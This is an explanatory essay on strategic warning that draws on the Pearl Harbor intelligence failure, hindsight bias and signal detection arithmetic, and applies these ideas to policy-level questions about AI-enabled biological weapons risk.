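# Strategic warning and the early signs of AI-enabled biological weapons

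## What strategic warning is

Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat that reaches decision-makers early enough for them to change plans, budgets or defences. The idea comes from military intelligence. According to *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 spurred the growth of the American intelligence services and led them to treat warning as a discipline of its own. For decades afterwards, analysts focused mostly on the threat of a sudden Soviet attack. Governments now want similar notice of cyberattacks, pandemics, unstable states and new technologies. The possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make biological weapons is a recent addition to these concerns.

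### The basic terms

In *Strategic Warning* (2003), Jack Davis, a writer on intelligence analysis at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, compared national defence to protecting a house. The comparison can be extended to cover the whole vocabulary of strategic warning.

A homeowner who hears that burglaries are rising in the neighbouring streets has strategic warning. She does not know whether or when a burglar will come to her house, but she has time to fit better locks, outdoor lights and an alarm. If a neighbour rings one night to say that a man is climbing over her back wall, she has tactical warning, which is notice that a particular attack is imminent or under way, with some detail of time, place or method. She can still call the police, but it is too late to change the locks.

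A signal is evidence that points to a real threat, such as a stranger who walks slowly down the street trying car doors. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant to the threat or points elsewhere, and it hides the signals. Couriers checking house numbers, a surveyor with a camera and teenagers taking a short cut are all noise to a homeowner watching for burglars. Signals and noise can look alike until the burglary has happened. Roberta Wohlstetter put this difficulty at the centre of her study of Pearl Harbor. A miss is a real threat for which nobody gave a warning or nobody acted on one. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that did not exist, as when a cat sets off the homeowner's motion sensor. The homeowner can make the sensor more sensitive and catch more burglars, but it will also produce more false alarms.

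Davis used the example of the house to argue that preparation can help even when the homeowner doesn't know when a burglar will come. Lights deter some burglars, locks stop others, and an alarm makes a burglar who gets in grab what he can and run. He acknowledged that the homeowner pays for all this without being sure that anyone will ever try to break in, and that her family may laugh at her for it.

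Analysts have never agreed where strategic warning stops and tactical warning begins. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the standard American handbook on warning during the Cold War, reserved "strategic" for the judgement that an enemy has decided, or probably decided, to use force. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in a more recent history, set a horizon of six months to two years. The Pentagon's Defense Warning Network uses months to years for strategic warning and hours or less for tactical. Proctor, a former senior analyst for that network, would drop both terms. He argues that fixed horizons let an office disown any threat outside its window, and that two offices can both miss a threat as it moves from one category to the other. Lead times also vary too much for one number to fit. An army may mobilise over months, whereas responding to a new technology may require research funded years ahead.

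Strategic warning can be defined by what people still have time to change, rather than by a set number of months. This definition avoids the problem of lead times. It doesn't address rivalry between offices, though probably no definition could.

### Detection, communication, response

A CIA account that Proctor cites describes a "fragile chain of warning". A threat emerges and gives off signals, collectors pick them up, analysts interpret them, somebody tells the decision-makers, and the decision-makers choose what to do. These links fall into three parts: detection, communication and response. Each part depends on the one before, so a failure in one wastes the work done in the others. If, for illustration, each part works 80% of the time and the parts fail independently, the whole chain works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of the time, or about half.

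Detection failed in September 1962, when American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis writes that they did not know how badly informed Nikita Khrushchev was about the seriousness of American warnings against doing so.

Failures of communication are harder for outsiders to see. Proctor describes analysts who put a warning on a slide or in a routine product and hope that the right person notices it. Even a warning that reaches the right person may not persuade them. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, reputedly told his intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

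Davis uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of a failure of response. He reads the public record as showing that the intelligence agencies had warned clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and that many responsible officials had received the warning and believed it. The government still did not take protective measures in proportion to the threat. Under the definition above, the attack was a miss even though the strategic warning was right. Davis was writing for a CIA centre, and his account favours the analysts, but he allows for hindsight and counts the intelligence agencies among those who failed to turn the warning into preparation.

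### Warning as communication

Proctor wanted a theory of warning that rested on more than anecdotes. He went through the literature and the official handbooks, interviewed 11 people from across the US intelligence community, and added the notes of a workshop that about 25 officials attended in May 2023. He tagged each significant idea, sorted the tags into groups, and stopped when new material no longer changed the groups, a procedure that social scientists call grounded theory. From 265 distinct tags he drew seven principles:

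1. Warning exists to counter surprise, or to soften its effects where nobody can prevent the event.
2. It needs a distinct mindset, one that attends to what is possible as well as to what is most likely.
3. It must leave decision-makers time to choose and to act.
4. The work runs all the way from spotting new threats, through ranking them, to noticing when one of them is turning into a crisis.
5. A warning is an explicit communication to somebody with the authority to act.
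6. It has to persuade.
7. It depends on the relationship between intelligence officers and the officials they serve, and especially on trust.

On this account, a warning is a message about an adverse change in the threat environment, meant to "prompt an informed decision". The recipient should know that she has been warned and by whom, so an accurate assessment that nobody recognises as a warning does not count as one. The sender should find out whether a decision followed.

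In much of the older literature, a warning succeeds only when somebody acts on it. The serving officers Proctor spoke to overwhelmingly thought it enough that the warning prompts a decision, including a decision to do nothing. Proctor agrees, because intelligence services are supposed to stay out of policy, and an analyst who must produce action is in effect campaigning for a policy. His minimum standard for success is therefore that a warning leads to a distinct decision point. This protects analysts' neutrality, but it also lets them claim success for a warning that officials considered and wrongly rejected.

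He also describes a dilemma that recurs throughout the subject. An early warning comes when decision-makers still have many options, but it rests on ambiguous evidence, so it is less likely to persuade anyone to act. By the time the evidence is convincing, most of the options are gone.

Proctor proposes replacing the division between strategic and tactical warning with four functions. Exploratory warning scans for new threats and ranks them. Transition warning follows a known threat as it moves from possible to probable. Dynamic warning serves people who are already in a crisis. Explicit warning, the delivery of the message, happens alongside the other three. AI-enabled biological weapons now belong mostly under transition warning, because many people have already identified the threat and the debate is about how near it is.

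The seven principles carefully describe how American practitioners and writers think about warning, but they have not been tested as a method for providing it. Proctor, an insider, coded the material himself, and he grants that another researcher might well have built a different theory from the same documents.

### Capability and intent

Analysts usually split a threat into capability (what an actor can do) and intent (what it means to do). Either can exist without the other. During much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the NATO countries could have attacked each other at almost any moment, though neither credibly intended to do so soon. Other actors issue threats for years without the means to carry them out.

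Capability usually shows before intent. An army needs barracks, fuel and exercises, and a weapons programme needs staff, money and equipment, all of which take time to assemble and leave traces. Only a few people know the intent, which can change overnight and may not exist yet. A US intelligence task force pointed out in 1992 that analysts cannot easily anticipate decisions that the people concerned have not made. Michael Handel, a scholar of strategic surprise, concluded that it is always safer to plan around an enemy's capabilities than around his intentions. Capabilities are easier to see than intentions but still hard to judge. Grabo observed that nearly every Western nation had at some time grossly misjudged those of another power.

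Small groups can have the intent to use a biological weapon before they have the capability. According to a short history of bioterrorism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), most attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing and weaponizing a pathogen is complex. The worry about AI is that it might supply some of the capability these groups lacked. Analysts can test a model before anyone has misused it, so they can examine one part of that capability without knowing who, if anyone, has the intent.

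Proctor thinks the formula is too narrow for today's range of threats, since no one plans a natural pandemic or a financial panic. The same is true of a laboratory accident. The formula still works well enough for deliberate misuse of AI.

### Novices, experts and uplift

Two kinds of AI system matter here. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They might help people without scientific training find and understand specialist knowledge, plan, and work out what went wrong. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. The best known is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. These tools are of little use to people who cannot judge their output or make the molecules, so the concern is that they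 might help experts attempt things that used to be beyond their ability.

More than 50 specialists discussed both possibilities at a meeting in Washington in June 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists organised with the Future of Life Institute. They described how AI could lower barriers for many people and also extend what a few people can do. A safeguard against one danger may miss the other, because the places to intervene differ between a chatbot with millions of users and a specialised tool with a few thousand. The two routes can also merge, because people increasingly connect AI systems to one another. A chatbot could in principle run a design tool for somebody who could not run it alone.

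Uplift, the usual measure of AI's effect, is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. In an invented example, if 10 people in 100 complete a harmless laboratory exercise using the internet, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points. Uplift depends on what people already have, so a chatbot that recites a textbook gives none to a reader with the textbook open. A model's score on a biology exam does not measure uplift, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. The size of the uplift from current systems is disputed.

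### Who warns and who decides

Traditionally, intelligence analysts warn and government officials decide. With AI-enabled biological weapons, warnings can also come from outside the intelligence services. Those services are best placed to learn about intent, but AI developers know most about capability, since they test their models before release and can monitor how customers use them. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests, and academics publish experiments and reviews. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is one attempt to combine this material for governments.

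The people who must decide are just as scattered. Developers choose whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Legislators and ministers write rules and pay for vaccines, disease surveillance and emergency stocks. Companies that make DNA to order decide which orders to accept. Within the US government, the defence, health and homeland security departments share responsibility, and it is unclear which of them, if any, should regulate an AI system that can design DNA. Nobody has authority over more than part of the problem, so it is hard to meet Proctor's requirement that a warning go to somebody with authority to act.

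Sometimes an AI developer both produces the warning and responds to it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after pre-release testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that tests its own model and chooses the response can move fast, but its employees must interpret ambiguous evidence about a product it wants to sell.

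### Why this case is hard

Analysts who watch for military attacks can study many past attacks. AI has not been decisive in any publicly known biological attack, so analysts cannot check a list of warning signs for such an attack against a real case. The Federation of American Scientists judged in January 2026 that many of the most consequential routes to harm "remain speculative". The lack of an attack is weak evidence that the threat is unreal, because there would also have been none if the threat were real but a few years off.

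The science is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve good and harmful ends. A model that helps a researcher design a vaccine draws on much the same biology that an attacker would want, and a student and an attacker may ask a chatbot the same question. Most of what an observer could see is therefore legitimate work, which is noise. Naturally occurring microbes add to the noise and have caused many of the false alarms at BioWatch, an American system meant to detect releases of biological agents in cities. These false alarms have reduced officials' trust in the system.

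AI systems also change within months, while careful studies take years. One participant at the Washington meeting pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had used models built in 2022. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Proctor found a similar dilemma in military warning, but troops on a border stay there long enough for an analyst to count them, whereas the public may already be using a newer AI model when a thorough study of the previous one is published.

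## Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from a Japanese carrier force attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed more than 2,400 people. The US government had expected war with Japan for weeks, and American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. After the war, many Americans found it hard to believe that the attack had surprised such a well-informed government. Some historians accused President Franklin Roosevelt of letting it happen to bring the country into the war.

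Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, gave a less sinister explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She used the records of the official inquiries to reconstruct what officials knew before the attack, and concluded that the government had plenty of evidence pointing to Pearl Harbor. Nobody put it together in time because it was scattered among several agencies and mixed with a great deal of evidence pointing to other places.

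### What Washington knew

The most valuable evidence came from MAGIC, the American name for decoded Japanese diplomatic traffic. In 1940, Army codebreakers had solved the main diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple. In November 1941 they read messages in which Tokyo gave its negotiators in Washington a deadline of 29 November, after which "things are automatically going to happen". Readers could see that war was close, but the messages could not reveal the target because the Japanese foreign ministry did not tell its diplomats where the armed forces would strike.

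Other evidence did indicate where Japan might attack. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, which gave Japan a chance to seize Siberia while the Soviet army was fighting in the west. When the Japanese cabinet fell in October, the US Navy Department told its commanders that war between Japan and Russia was a strong possibility. By November there was better evidence of a move south. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history of the Navy's codebreakers, describes how radio analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines followed Japanese ships and aircraft as they gathered around Taiwan and in the Palau islands.

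On 27 November the Navy Department sent the Pacific commanders a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces the text. The department expected an attack within days on the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land between Thailand and Malaya) or possibly Borneo, and did not mention Hawaii as a target. The Army sent a similar warning to General Walter Short, who commanded the troops and aircraft defending Hawaii. Short thought the main danger was sabotage and ordered his men to park the aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easier to bomb.

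The evidence of a move south was accurate. Japan attacked Malaya, Thailand and the Philippines at almost the same time as Pearl Harbor. A convoy off Taiwan was therefore a signal to anyone trying to protect the Philippines but noise to anyone trying to protect Hawaii. Noise can be accurate and important, and in this case much of it was good intelligence about another part of the same war.

The garrison in Hawaii had also been through earlier alarms. In June 1940 the War Department ordered it to prepare for a possible raid from across the Pacific. The troops stood ready for weeks, but no raid came. Washington sent further warnings in July 1941, when the United States froze Japanese assets, and again in October. In Wohlstetter's account, such false alarms made the commanders less responsive to the next warning.

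### One message, before and after

In September 1941, Tokyo instructed its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. American stations intercepted the message, but codebreakers did not decode it until October. According to Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, the codebreakers had too much work and gave consular messages a low priority.

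The message was harder to interpret in October 1941 than it is now. Readers today are likely to see preparations for an air raid, since bomber crews need to know exactly where their targets are. But at the time, Japanese consulates routinely reported on foreign warships, and Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Some officers suspected a plan for sabotage. Others thought Tokyo wanted to shorten the consul's reports or was just being thorough. All these readings were reasonable, although the interest in exact positions was unusual.

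At least one officer took it more seriously. Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking section in Washington, drafted a blunt warning of a possible attack for Admiral Husband Kimmel, the commander of the Pacific Fleet. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the Navy's chief of war plans, had taken control of what intelligence went to the fleet, and he blocked the warning. Johnson, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), blames Turner's feud with the heads of naval intelligence and communications. Noise explains why most readers overlooked the message, but Safford had already picked it out, so noise doesn't explain why Kimmel never saw it.

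It is unclear whether the message would have changed much in Hawaii. Joseph Rochefort, who led the Navy's codebreakers there, later testified that he could only have passed the diplomatic messages to Kimmel, who would have followed instructions from Washington (quoted in Station HYPO, *Foot Notes*, 2018). Kimmel argued in his memoirs that Washington had withheld information he needed. Both men had reputations at stake, and neither could know what Kimmel would have done if he had been warned.

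### Expectations, secrecy and divided agencies

In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, rejected the idea that the government had been inattentive. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," he wrote. "We just expected wrong." He called the underlying fault a "poverty of expectations", meaning "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

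In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Thomas Schelling argued that planners mistake unfamiliar dangers for improbable ones. The people who plan for war also have to bargain with allies, rival services and legislators, which is easier if everyone concentrates on a few vivid dangers. A danger that nobody has discussed then looks strange, so planners assume it is improbable and stop thinking about it. On this view, a government can read every report competently and still miss an attack because it never considered that attack.

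Schelling also thought Americans had forgotten that a good deterrent can be an excellent target. Roosevelt based the fleet at Pearl Harbor in May 1940 to deter Japan. Parker recounts that the fleet's commander, Admiral James Richardson, objected that the ships would be too exposed there. Roosevelt later replaced him with Kimmel.

Prejudice narrowed expectations further. In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article for the CIA, Northridge recalls a widespread American belief that Japanese men had eyesight too poor for flying and bombing. He also describes a military intelligence assessment from around the time of the attack, which covered possible raids by Japanese cruisers on merchant ships near Panama but not the possibility of Japanese surface ships approaching Hawaii. Yet in January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, had passed on to Washington a rumour from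 the Peruvian minister that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor if trouble came. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the government had neither the sources in Japan to check the rumour nor an independent agency to compare it with other reports.

The attack also looked too reckless to be likely. In *Theory of Surprise*, the intelligence scholar Wirtz develops a paradox from Michael Handel. A weaker country may gamble on an operation that can succeed only if its opponent is unprepared. The stronger country dismisses the operation as foolish and does not prepare for it, which makes it less risky. Most of the Americans found a raid on Hawaii implausible, as Japan's planners needed them to.

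Secrecy kept the evidence from people who might have combined it. In the spring of 1941 Germany warned Japan that its diplomatic messages were not safe. Tokyo did not act on the warning, but the Americans learned of it and cut the number of people who saw MAGIC. From then on Kimmel received only vague summaries. Even the few who still saw the messages could not study them properly. An officer carried the decoded texts around Washington, gave each reader a few minutes with them, and took them away, so Roosevelt and his senior advisers had to remember what earlier messages had said. After somebody found a decoded text in an Oval Office wastebasket, the Army stopped sending the president full texts for several months.

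The agencies were no better organised for analysis. The Army's and Navy's codebreakers worked for the communications branches and only decoded, translated and forwarded messages. Johnson writes that apparently only one man in Army intelligence, Colonel Rufus Bratton, was trying to relate the different sources on the Far East to one another. Consular messages, radio analysis and the ambassador's rumour therefore went to different people, and nobody was assigned to compare them.

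### Why the signals look clear now

In a later article, *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), Wohlstetter compared people who look back on a surprise attack to readers who start a detective story at the last page. They can pick out the clues easily because they know the answer. She also noticed that historians of Pearl Harbor remembered the signals but forgot the confusion around them.

Ten years later the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about how the war had ended, and told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the facts in the passage.

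| Outcome | Average estimate from students told no outcome | Average estimate from students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students rated an outcome 15 to 23 percentage points more probable when they believed it had happened. They also judged different facts in the passage relevant depending on the ending they had read. This second finding matters more for warning, because telling signals from noise means deciding which facts are relevant.

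It can be sensible to learn from an outcome, since a British victory in a war is some evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff therefore ran another experiment in which he told students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave inflated estimates, so they could not set the knowledge aside. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had occurred.

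The students judged a little-known war from a few sentences, so the figures don't measure how far hindsight distorts the judgement of a historian with thousands of documents. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham pooled 122 studies in 1991 and found that the average effect of hindsight was small. Even so, the experiments are a good reason to distrust anyone who finds the message about ship positions obvious. They don't prove that the attack was unforeseeable, because a signal can look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time and still have been clear enough to deserve a response.

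### Messages that nobody could read

Wohlstetter's explanation holds only if the important signals were there to find. David Kahn (1991), a historian of codebreaking, denied that they were in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor*. He pointed out that nothing the Americans decoded before the attack mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. He thought the United States had failed at collection rather than analysis. It had no spies in the Japanese naval command, did not regularly watch the fleet from the air, and employed too few people on naval codes.

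The political scientist Ariel Levite made a similar argument in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987) by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then Rochefort's team could read part of JN-25, the Japanese navy's main operational code. They worked out that Midway was the next target, and American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers there. Levite concluded that analysts and commanders can use warning well when they have information of that quality.

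The disagreement is about two kinds of failure. A signal is hidden if an agency has it but fails to recognise it among everything else, and absent if the agency never collected it. Better analysis can uncover only hidden signals.

Parker, who worked at the NSA for 32 years, provides the best evidence for Kahn and Levite's view. Between early September and 4 December 1941, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in JN-25 and several lesser systems, but nobody was reading them as they came in. Translators worked through the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946, and Parker argues that, if read in time, these messages would have revealed the missing carriers and other major parts of the strike force. According to the foreword to his study, they showed a large carrier force preparing for a distant objective in the Pacific, far from Indochina or the Philippines. Such evidence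 would not have named Pearl Harbor, but it would have undermined the belief that all the carriers were going south or staying at home.

These messages do not fit neatly into either category. The Americans had intercepted them but could not read them, largely because of earlier decisions about staff and priorities. Until August 1941, only four American officers, working with a British team in Singapore, were trying to break the current version of JN-25. The codebreakers in Hawaii, reputedly the Navy's best, were working on a different naval code that they never solved. Intercepts from the Pacific travelled to Washington by ship or seaplane, and diplomatic messages took precedence there, partly because the codebreakers could already read them.

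Expectations affected even the search for evidence. When analysts could not read a message, they could still learn from its call signs, addresses and point of origin. The Japanese navy changed its call signs on 1 November, and the Hawaii unit identified the carrier fleet's new call sign two days later. As Parker reads the record, the unit then neglected to review that fleet's October traffic. For more than two weeks the analysts apparently examined only messages that they could connect with the move south. Because they expected a southern attack, they collected more evidence of one, which must have made the expectation look better founded. This poverty of expectations was part of the reason for the lack of evidence that Kahn complained about.

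Rochefort's unit also told Kimmel that it had lost track of four carriers. Kimmel's staff assumed that carriers they could not hear were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculate that the fleet's radio silence was informative.

Parker's argument is also open to the charge of hindsight. The translators of 1945 knew which fleet to look for and what it had done. In November 1941 the same messages would have arrived among thousands of others, and the people reading them expected an attack in South-East Asia. Wirtz notes that after an attack, investigators can generally find accurate evidence of it somewhere in the system, but that the victim lacked the context to make sense of it. The comparison with Midway has a similar weakness. By June 1942 the Americans could read more of the Japanese code, but they were also at war and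 no longer thought a carrier raid far-fetched, so we cannot tell from Levite's two cases how much each change contributed.

Kahn and Levite are right that Wohlstetter gave too little weight to collection. She did not have access to the naval messages, which remained secret until long after her book appeared. But the unread messages do not refute her account of how officials handled the evidence they could read.

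### Who decides what counts as a signal

Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn criticise the comparison with signals and noise in *Constructing Cassandra* (2013). A radio operator filtering out static knows that somebody is transmitting, but intelligence analysts can't be sure of that. They first have to decide which questions to ask and which sources to trust, and Jones and Silberzahn argue that an agency's culture shapes those decisions before any evidence arrives. They studied four events that surprised the CIA: the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In their account, the agency tended to ignore dissenters who saw the danger because it recruited similar people, sought consensus, valued secrets above public information and put too much faith in a scientific style of analysis.

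The Navy had similar habits in 1941, before the CIA existed, and they affected what it could notice regardless of what the Japanese transmitted. Its commanders distrusted conclusions drawn from radio patterns, especially when nobody could read the messages. Parker compares the standing of such reports to that of rumour. Until 1942 the Navy also told its codebreakers to study foreign codes mainly for ways to improve its own, rather than for intelligence in the messages.

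Public information might have helped too. Northridge tells of a university professor who said in a lecture on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend, and would almost certainly raid Hawaii to stop reinforcements reaching the Philippines. He had relied on newspapers and his own knowledge of Asia. The story shows that someone could imagine the attack without secret intelligence. But it is weak evidence that the government should have predicted the attack, because nobody knows how many other lecturers confidently predicted something else.

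Cultural explanations are hard to test because, after any surprise, a critic can usually find a habit that would account for the missed evidence. Midway is also a problem for the theory, since many of the same Navy codebreakers succeeded there within six months. Pearl Harbor may have shocked them into new habits, but better access to JN-25 is a simpler explanation for much of their success.

### What an agency would do differently

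An agency that accepted Kahn's and Levite's diagnosis would spend any additional money on collection. In 1941, it would have put more linguists and codebreakers on JN-25, sped up communications with the Pacific and tried to recruit spies in the Japanese navy. It would also have asked which sources could reveal an attack on Hawaii, instead of relying on diplomatic messages because they were easy to read.

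An agency that accepted Wohlstetter's argument would pay close attention to how it handles the evidence it already holds. It would combine secret and open sources, have a few analysts study all of them over time, and pass their conclusions to the commanders at risk. Its analysts would write down their assumptions and keep considering several possible attacks, including some that seemed unlikely. Wohlstetter did not think this would remove uncertainty, and she also wanted governments to prepare a range of responses suited to ambiguous information.

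Collecting more intelligence can make it harder to analyze. If the Navy had doubled the number of decoded messages in 1941 without hiring more analysts, the same few readers would have had twice as much to remember. But even an excellent analyst could not have found the carriers in diplomatic messages that never mentioned them. An agency therefore needs to know which kind of signal it lacks before deciding how to spend its money.

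With AI-enabled biological weapons, a single company can face both problems. A developer that monitors its chatbot may have a record of a dangerous conversation hidden among many legitimate ones, and better analysis might find it. But the developer usually cannot see what a user does in a laboratory, or what people do with a model they have downloaded to their own computers. Somebody else would have to collect that evidence.

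Jones and Silberzahn would start with an agency's people. They would have it recruit from a wider range of backgrounds, give dissenters a protected route to senior officials, and examine why it trusts some kinds of evidence more than others. In 1941 such an agency might have asked why its commanders gave so much weight to diplomatic messages and so little to patterns in radio traffic.

Fischhoff's experiments suggest an easier measure that would help under any of these explanations. Analysts can record their estimates, with dates and reasons, before they know the outcome. Investigators can then compare a missed warning with what the analysts believed at the time. They can also give new readers the full file, including the noise, without telling them the outcome.

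## The arithmetic of misses and false alarms

Analysts who record their estimates in advance can later count their mistakes. They have to count misses and false alarms separately, because an agency can avoid all misses by warning of everything, or all false alarms by never warning at all. Signal detection theory, which grew out of military research on detecting aircraft by radar, provides separate measures of how well a person can tell real threats from harmless events and how readily that person raises the alarm. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommended it to American intelligence agencies for scoring their predictions.

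### Two overlapping curves

Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the classic example of a radar operator in the Second World War, who watches a screen for marks that could be aircraft, birds or rain. Aircraft tend to make brighter marks, but a distant aircraft can look dimmer than a nearby flock.

Suppose he scores every mark for brightness. The scores of the harmless marks form a bell-shaped curve around a low value, and the scores of the aircraft form another around a higher value. The curves overlap, so a mark with a score in the overlap could be either. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves have the same width.

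The operator's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's width. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and he can only guess. He also chooses a cut-off and reports an aircraft when a mark scores above it. His hit rate is the share of aircraft that score above the cut-off, and his false alarm rate is the share of harmless marks that do.

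An operator who reports 80% of aircraft and 10% of harmless marks has a cut-off 0.84 standard deviations below the aircraft peak and 1.28 above the harmless peak. His d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The table shows what happens if he moves the cut-off or gets a better radar, with each cut-off measured from the harmless peak.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Cut-off | Aircraft reported | Aircraft missed | Harmless marks reported |
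|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | 2.00 | 55% | 45% | 2% |
| 2.12 | 1.28 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 2.12 | 0.50 | 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 3.00 | 1.50 | 93% | 7% | 7% |

With the original radar, lowering the cut-off from 1.28 to 0.50 reduces misses from 20% to 5% but triples the false alarms. A better radar, with a d′ of 3, moves the curves further apart, so the operator can have fewer misses and fewer false alarms than he had with the original radar at a cut-off of 1.28.

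Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. A strict cut-off falls near the bottom left, with few hits and few false alarms, and a lax one falls near the top right. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line, because a guesser is as likely to report a bird as an aircraft. Better evidence bends the curve towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen aircraft scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless mark. That chance is 50% for a guesser and about 93% at a d′ of 2.12.

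The word "sensitivity" can mislead here, because turning up the homeowner's motion sensor lowers its cut-off without making it any better at telling burglars from cats.

### Choosing between the errors

Every point on an ROC curve represents the same skill at telling real threats from false ones. McClelland points out that the choice between points depends on how much someone fears a miss or a false alarm, which can change after a disaster. In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* tracked an Iraqi fighter but did not treat it as hostile. The fighter fired two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of another American warship in the region, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the miss probably made commanders more willing to fire. He suggests a similar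 link between the missed attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later false alarm over Iraqi weapons.

Experiments support the general idea, since people shift their cut-offs when researchers change the consequences of the two errors. The historical links are conjecture. The crew of the *Vincennes* might have made the same mistake even if nobody had attacked the *Stark* a year earlier.

In *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, the political scientist Steve Chan (1979) argued that assessing warnings requires considering the policies they serve as well as their accuracy. He also cautioned that retrospective case studies of intelligence failures contain important biases. Signal detection theory supports both points. Whether an agency warned too rarely depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, and those consequences depend on policy. Investigators of a successful attack will also tend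 to find that a lower cut-off would have caught it, but they won't see the false alarms it would have produced unless they study quiet periods too.

People who seem to disagree about the probability of a disaster may instead disagree about the cut-off for issuing a warning. Philip Tetlock's "superforecasting" programme tried to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, using questions that events would soon settle. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and several colleagues criticised it as a poor guide to extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the two programmes are complementary. Theirs aims for many hits with few false alarms, whereas Taleb's group wants alerts about dangers to whole systems even if a high proportion prove false. The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but the distinction is sound, though it doesn't settle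 which cut-off an agency should use.

### What one sign is worth

In an invented example, a security service watches small groups for any that are trying to make a biological weapon. One indicator, such as an unexplained purchase of laboratory equipment, appears in 80% of the groups that are trying and 10% of the groups that are not. The indicator is therefore eight times as likely to appear in a group that is trying. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it measures the indicator's diagnosticity.

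Suppose 2% of 10,000 groups are trying to acquire a biological weapon, so 200 are a threat and 9,800 are not. The indicator appears in 160 of the 200 and in 980 of the 9,800. Of the 1,140 groups that show it, about 14% are a threat.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer faster when the probabilities are written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

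At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 2 to 98. The indicator multiplies them by eight, giving 16 to 98, or a probability of about 14%. The same indicator would raise the probability to only 1.6% if the base rate were 0.2%, and to 47% if it were 10%.

People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. The indicator's false alarm rate is 10%, meaning it appears in one harmless group out of ten. But at a base rate of 2%, 86% of the groups that show it are harmless, because harmless groups are so much more common. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 2% of a company's staff use drugs, only 28% of those who test positive are users, even though the test is far better than most medical diagnosis.

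His example also shows why the percentage of correct answers is a poor way to judge a test for rare events. Out of 1,000 employees, the test gives the right result for 950. A manager who skipped the test and declared everybody clean would be right about 980 of them but would miss all 20 users.

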